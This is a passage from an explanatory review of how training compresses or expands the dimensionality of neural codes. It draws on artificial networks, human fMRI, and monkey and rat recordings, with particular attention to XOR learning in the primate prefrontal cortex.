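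Two units are enough to produce this arrangement. Let x and y be the blob's positions, each between −2 and 2. Unit 1 receives x plus a context input of 2 in the horizontal task and −2 in the vertical task. Unit 2 receives y plus a context input of −2 in the horizontal task and 2 in the vertical task. Because these are ReLU units, unit 1 outputs zero throughout the vertical task and unit 2 outputs zero throughout the horizontal task. Adding the two activities and subtracting 2 gives x in the horizontal task and y in the vertical task. In each task the 25 images collapse to five points on one unit's axis. This makes the network less flexible, because no readout can recover y during the horizontal task.

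The trained rich networks worked in much the same way, though they weakened the irrelevant position without erasing it. Up to about 60% of their hidden units responded in only one of the tasks. When Flesch and colleagues silenced those units, accuracy fell to about 70%, while silencing the units that responded in both tasks did not lower it. In the lazy networks, silencing either group had about the same effect.

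Flesch and colleagues also moved networks with an initial weight scale of 3.0 into the rich regime by adding a penalty on large weights. They therefore treat the initial scale as a convenient way to produce a range of codes, not as a model of how synapses start out. Changing the learning rate tenfold somewhat affected how far the weights moved but did not remove the difference between the regimes.

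### Looking for the rich code in brains

Flesch and colleagues then looked for the two perpendicular strips in human brain activity. Thirty-two volunteers, 31 of whom provided usable fMRI data, learned by trial and error which trees would grow in two gardens. Growth depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Accuracy rose from 64% before the main training to 88% in the scanner.

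In three frontal and parietal areas, the similarities between activity patterns matched the perpendicular strips better than a full grid. In these areas, a linear readout trained on a feature in the garden where it mattered could not reliably decode that feature in the garden where it was irrelevant, but in early visual cortex it could. Participants whose frontal and parietal codes matched the strips more closely also drew more accurate boundaries between good and bad trees, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.38.

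The evidence on dimensionality is weaker. Explaining 95% of the variance took 9 components in early visual cortex but 15 to 19 in the frontal and parietal areas, the opposite of what a simple reading of the theory suggests. Flesch and colleagues found that two components were enough to detect the strips and that keeping more than six brought no measurable benefit. The predicted pattern therefore occupies few dimensions, but the remaining components could hold noise, which inflates such counts, or information that the analysis did not look for. The volunteers were also scanned only after training, so the images cannot show whether dimensionality had fallen.

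Evidence from monkeys is mixed. Flesch and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the frontal eye fields of two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on context. In monkey A, the perpendicular strips gave the best fit, and decoding them became much harder with fewer than three components. In monkey F, a code for colour alone fitted best, and the neurons responded only weakly to motion even when motion determined the answer. Monkey A's activity resembled the grid early in each trial and became task-specific only in the second half.

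### Why gradient descent both compresses and expands

In Flesch and colleagues' networks, small weights led to compression. Recanatesi and colleagues describe another source, the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Training on small batches makes the weights jitter around their average values. Suppose each readout weight w varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ. If h₁, h₂, … are the activities of the hidden units, averaging the squared error over this jitter gives

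average error = error without jitter + σ² × (h₁² + h₂² + …)

The second term penalises all activity, whether or not the readout uses it. Suppose two hidden units have readout weights of 1 and 0. Training silences the unit with weight 0, because this reduces the penalty without affecting the answer. Silencing the other unit would ruin the answer, and with σ = 0.1 the best compromise keeps its activity at 99% of its value without jitter. The penalty therefore removes directions that the readout does not use and leaves the ones it needs. In XOR, the product direction carries the answer, so training keeps it, or has to create it if the hidden layer lacks it.

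Recanatesi and colleagues tested this on a seven-layer network that classified photographs of clothing. Adding noise to the weights during training made dimensionality fall more steeply through the layers, and smaller batches also strengthened the compression. In a separate network, doubling the number of units in each layer barely changed the dimensionality but raised accuracy by 2.1 points. The derivation assumes the weight noise is equal in all directions, but the noise of gradient descent is correlated across weights, so the formula is more useful for explaining why compression occurs than for predicting how much.

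Their trained networks showed the early expansion and late compression. The ReLU step raised dimensionality by a factor of about 1.16 on average, and the compression came mainly from the weights applied before that step. Training raised long-distance dimensionality in every layer of only one network. They suspect that this network extracted only local features before training, and that training then spread these features out over the whole set of images.

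Farrell (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Robust Representations by Dynamically Balancing Compression and Expansion*, found that recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another, also learn to raise or lower dimensionality to match the task, depending on the dynamics they start with. Farrell (2020), in *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, explains this as a balance between telling different objects apart, which is easier with more dimensions, and treating different examples of one object alike, which is easier with fewer. Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks*, attribute the balance to gradient-based learning itself, so no separate rule is needed to control dimensionality.

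Lazy and rich training are the ends of a continuum, but the code need not change gradually along it. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* treats the amount of feature learning in a recurrent network as an adjustable quantity. Its theory includes a phase transition to low-dimensional dynamics, which does not occur in networks that stay close to their random starting point.

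### When compression harms transfer

A code that discards all the information the current task doesn't need will work poorly on a later task that needs it. Chou and colleagues found that, among image networks, those that had compressed their original classes most did worst when a new readout had to learn other classes. All the networks had classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so training accuracy did not predict which would do worst. The geometry of their representations of the training images did, without any held-out data.

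Chou and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that networks rely on shortcuts. For example, a network that recognises cows partly by the grass behind them can do well on typical photographs while using few features, but those features are of little use for classes that grass does not help to distinguish.

The harm from strong compression also depends on whether the hidden features can still change, because it lasts when they are frozen but is more like a delay when the network can keep learning. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights of publicly available networks on a new task, the older and newer versions of each network eventually performed about equally well, although the older versions sometimes learned faster at first.

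*The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* comes closer to a causal test. People and artificial networks learned a task, then had to switch to a feature they had previously ignored. Both were less flexible after longer initial training. When the researchers also trained networks to reconstruct their inputs, the code stayed higher-dimensional and the networks lost less flexibility. But the reconstruction objective could have helped by preserving the ignored feature, and the higher dimensionality may only reflect that.

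Higher dimensionality is not always better. In the 52 image networks that Yadav compared, those with a higher participation ratio in the last layer tended to be more accurate. But the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was −0.96 in eight language models fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and −0.94 in four models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

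The number of classes may explain the reversal. If training collapses each class to a point and the points are equally far apart, K classes have a participation ratio of K − 1. The most accurate language models came close to this value, and the least accurate were far above it:

| Task | Classes | K − 1 | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 1 | 1.27 (95.3% correct) | 4.43 (83.5%) |
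| Sentence pairs | 3 | 2 | 1.89 (81.8%) | 5.21 (65.5%) |

The image networks that Yadav trained on ten classes approached 9, the number of directions those classes require, from below. The participation ratio was 4.2 in the most accurate network and 1.9 in the least accurate. On this reading, accurate networks tend towards the number of directions their classes require, rather than sharing a preference for high or low dimensionality. Yadav's contrast between models that classify and models that generate text does not explain the reversal between the image networks and the fine-tuned language models, because both classified.

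One of Yadav's interventions supports the same reading. In a network trained on ten classes, keeping only 9 of the 512 components in the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, while keeping 8 lowered it by 3 points. Nine is the number of directions that ten class centres can span. The other 503 components were almost useless for those ten classes, but Yadav did not test whether a readout for new classes would need them.

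Yadav also found that the more accurate image networks reduced the participation ratio by a larger factor between their first and last layers. They could still end with a higher ratio if they started with a much higher one. For example, a network that goes from 300 to 30 has a tenfold reduction, while one that goes from 30 to 10 has only a threefold reduction but ends with a lower ratio.

### Monkeys learning XOR from scratch

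Most recordings begin after the animals have mastered their task, so they cannot show what learning changed. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the first day of learning. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two predicted reward. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond were rewarded, and the other two combinations were not. The shapes were also narrow or wide, but width did not affect the reward.

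The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Over several weeks, they looked away early more and more often on trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they had learned the rule. Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during this period and divided the sessions into four stages.

In the first stage, linear readouts could decode colour, shape and their XOR, and the neurons' responses to these three variables were as scattered as random mixing would produce. By the fourth stage, readout accuracy had fallen for colour, shape and width but had not changed significantly for XOR. Mean accuracy over all 35 balanced rules, the usual measure of shattering dimensionality, had also fallen. The neurons had moved towards responding to XOR alone.

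Wójcik and colleagues found that the first principal component's share of variance rose from 47% to 58% over learning. They calculated this across the four combinations of colour and shape, which can span at most three dimensions. If the other two dimensions shared the remaining variance equally, the participation ratio fell from about 2.8 to about 2.4. The code clearly became lower-dimensional, but late in learning it was still far from one-dimensional.

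XOR also predicted the reward, so a growing signal of expected reward could be mistaken for an abstract code. To address this, Wójcik and colleagues reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched, a rule of the XOR form in which both answers could earn a reward. In those recordings, learning changed the neural code in the same direction. The team also ran a second experiment with the original two monkeys.

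This experiment added pink and khaki to blue and green, keeping the same relationship between colour, shape and reward. Each colour now indicated one of two contexts, which determined which shape would bring the reward. The analysis used activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

At first, how strongly a neuron distinguished the contexts with the old colours did not predict its response to the new ones (correlation −0.15). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a context readout trained on one pair of colours worked as well on the other pair as a readout trained on both. Meanwhile, the neurons came to carry less information about which pair a colour belonged to. XOR transferred to the new colours from the first stage, but context transferred only after weeks of practice. The monkeys also told rewarded from unrewarded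 trials better in their first sessions with the new colours than in their first sessions with the old ones.

These results come from few animals, and Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes before every session, so they recorded different neurons at each stage. They also rescaled each neuron's firing rate within each session, which hides any overall change in activity.

Penalising activity could produce the same change. Wójcik and colleagues trained artificial networks of 400 units to predict the reward, with and without a penalty on squared firing rates. The units kept random mixed selectivity without it, but ended up responding only to XOR when the penalty was strong. This penalty has the same form as the one Recanatesi and colleagues derived from noisy weights. Because the networks received XOR as an input, they show only how learning could select a useful feature, not how it would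 build one. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* varies noise and the penalty on firing rates in recurrent networks and compares them with prefrontal recordings. The comparison suggests that metabolic cost falls as animals learn, but similar activity does not prove that brains and networks share a mechanism.

### Does learning raise or lower dimensionality?

The monkeys' code shrank, but Wakhloo and colleagues predict that the best code expands with experience. The task-related activity of their maze-running rats did expand.

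Part of the conflict arises because the theory finds the best code for many tasks at once, so every variable is useful for some of them, whereas the monkeys learned one rule with two outcomes. One direction is enough for such a rule, however many examples the learner has seen. Johnston and Fusi showed in artificial networks that training on one task produces a code close to a line, while training on several tasks preserves all the variables that the tasks share.

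The kind of code training produces seems to depend on how many variables guide the animal's behaviour. The number of tasks does not explain the difference, because the rats and the XOR monkeys each had only one. A rat running through a maze has to keep track of its position and movement, whereas the XOR monkeys needed one binary answer. The monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen, and in what order, needed far more variables, and their prefrontal code came close to the maximum number of separable rules.

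Irrelevant variables account for another part. Total dimensionality can fall while the dimensionality of the relevant part rises. Suppose activity represents two relevant variables and eight irrelevant ones, each along its own direction:

| | Early in learning | Late in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the relevant variables | 4 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Variance of each irrelevant variable | 1 | 0.1 |
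| Participation ratio of all activity | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Participation ratio of the relevant part | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The rats' recordings showed both trends at once during the first four sessions. In the monkeys, the readout of width declined along with the separate readouts of colour and shape. The relevant part of the monkeys' code had only one variable and could not expand, so their recordings cannot test the prediction.

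Studies can also appear to conflict because they use different measures. Mean accuracy over all balanced rules falls when colour becomes harder to decode on single trials, even if the average patterns still span every direction. The first principal component's share of the variance rises if one signal grows, even if nothing else shrinks. Wakhloo and colleagues measured the participation ratio of activity related to continuous position and velocity, whereas Wójcik and colleagues compared averages for four conditions. The choice of measure cannot account for the monkey result, though, because the decoders, the principal components and the selectivity of single neurons all changed in the same direction.

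Wójcik and colleagues also offer an explanation based on training history. Their monkeys saw the whole task from the first day, and width was never relevant. Other laboratories often teach a task in parts or in blocks, so a feature that is useless at first can become useful later, which could encourage animals to keep representing it. The idea is plausible, but comparing laboratories cannot test it, because their tasks, brain areas and analyses also differ. The link between high dimensionality and correct choices in the object-memory monkeys does not contradict the XOR result, because it comes from comparing correct and error trials in trained animals, while the XOR result concerns changes between early and late learning.

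Researchers know more about what shapes the code in artificial networks than in animals, because in networks they can vary one factor at a time. Smaller starting weights, noise in the weights, and penalties on large weights or on activity each push hidden layers towards the directions the task needs. Adding tasks that depend on further variables preserves more directions. The well-supported finding in animals is that when monkeys practise a single XOR rule for weeks, their prefrontal activity keeps information about the answer but loses information about features the rule does not need. No one has yet tested whether the lost dimensions return when the same animals must learn a second rule, such as one that depends on colour alone.
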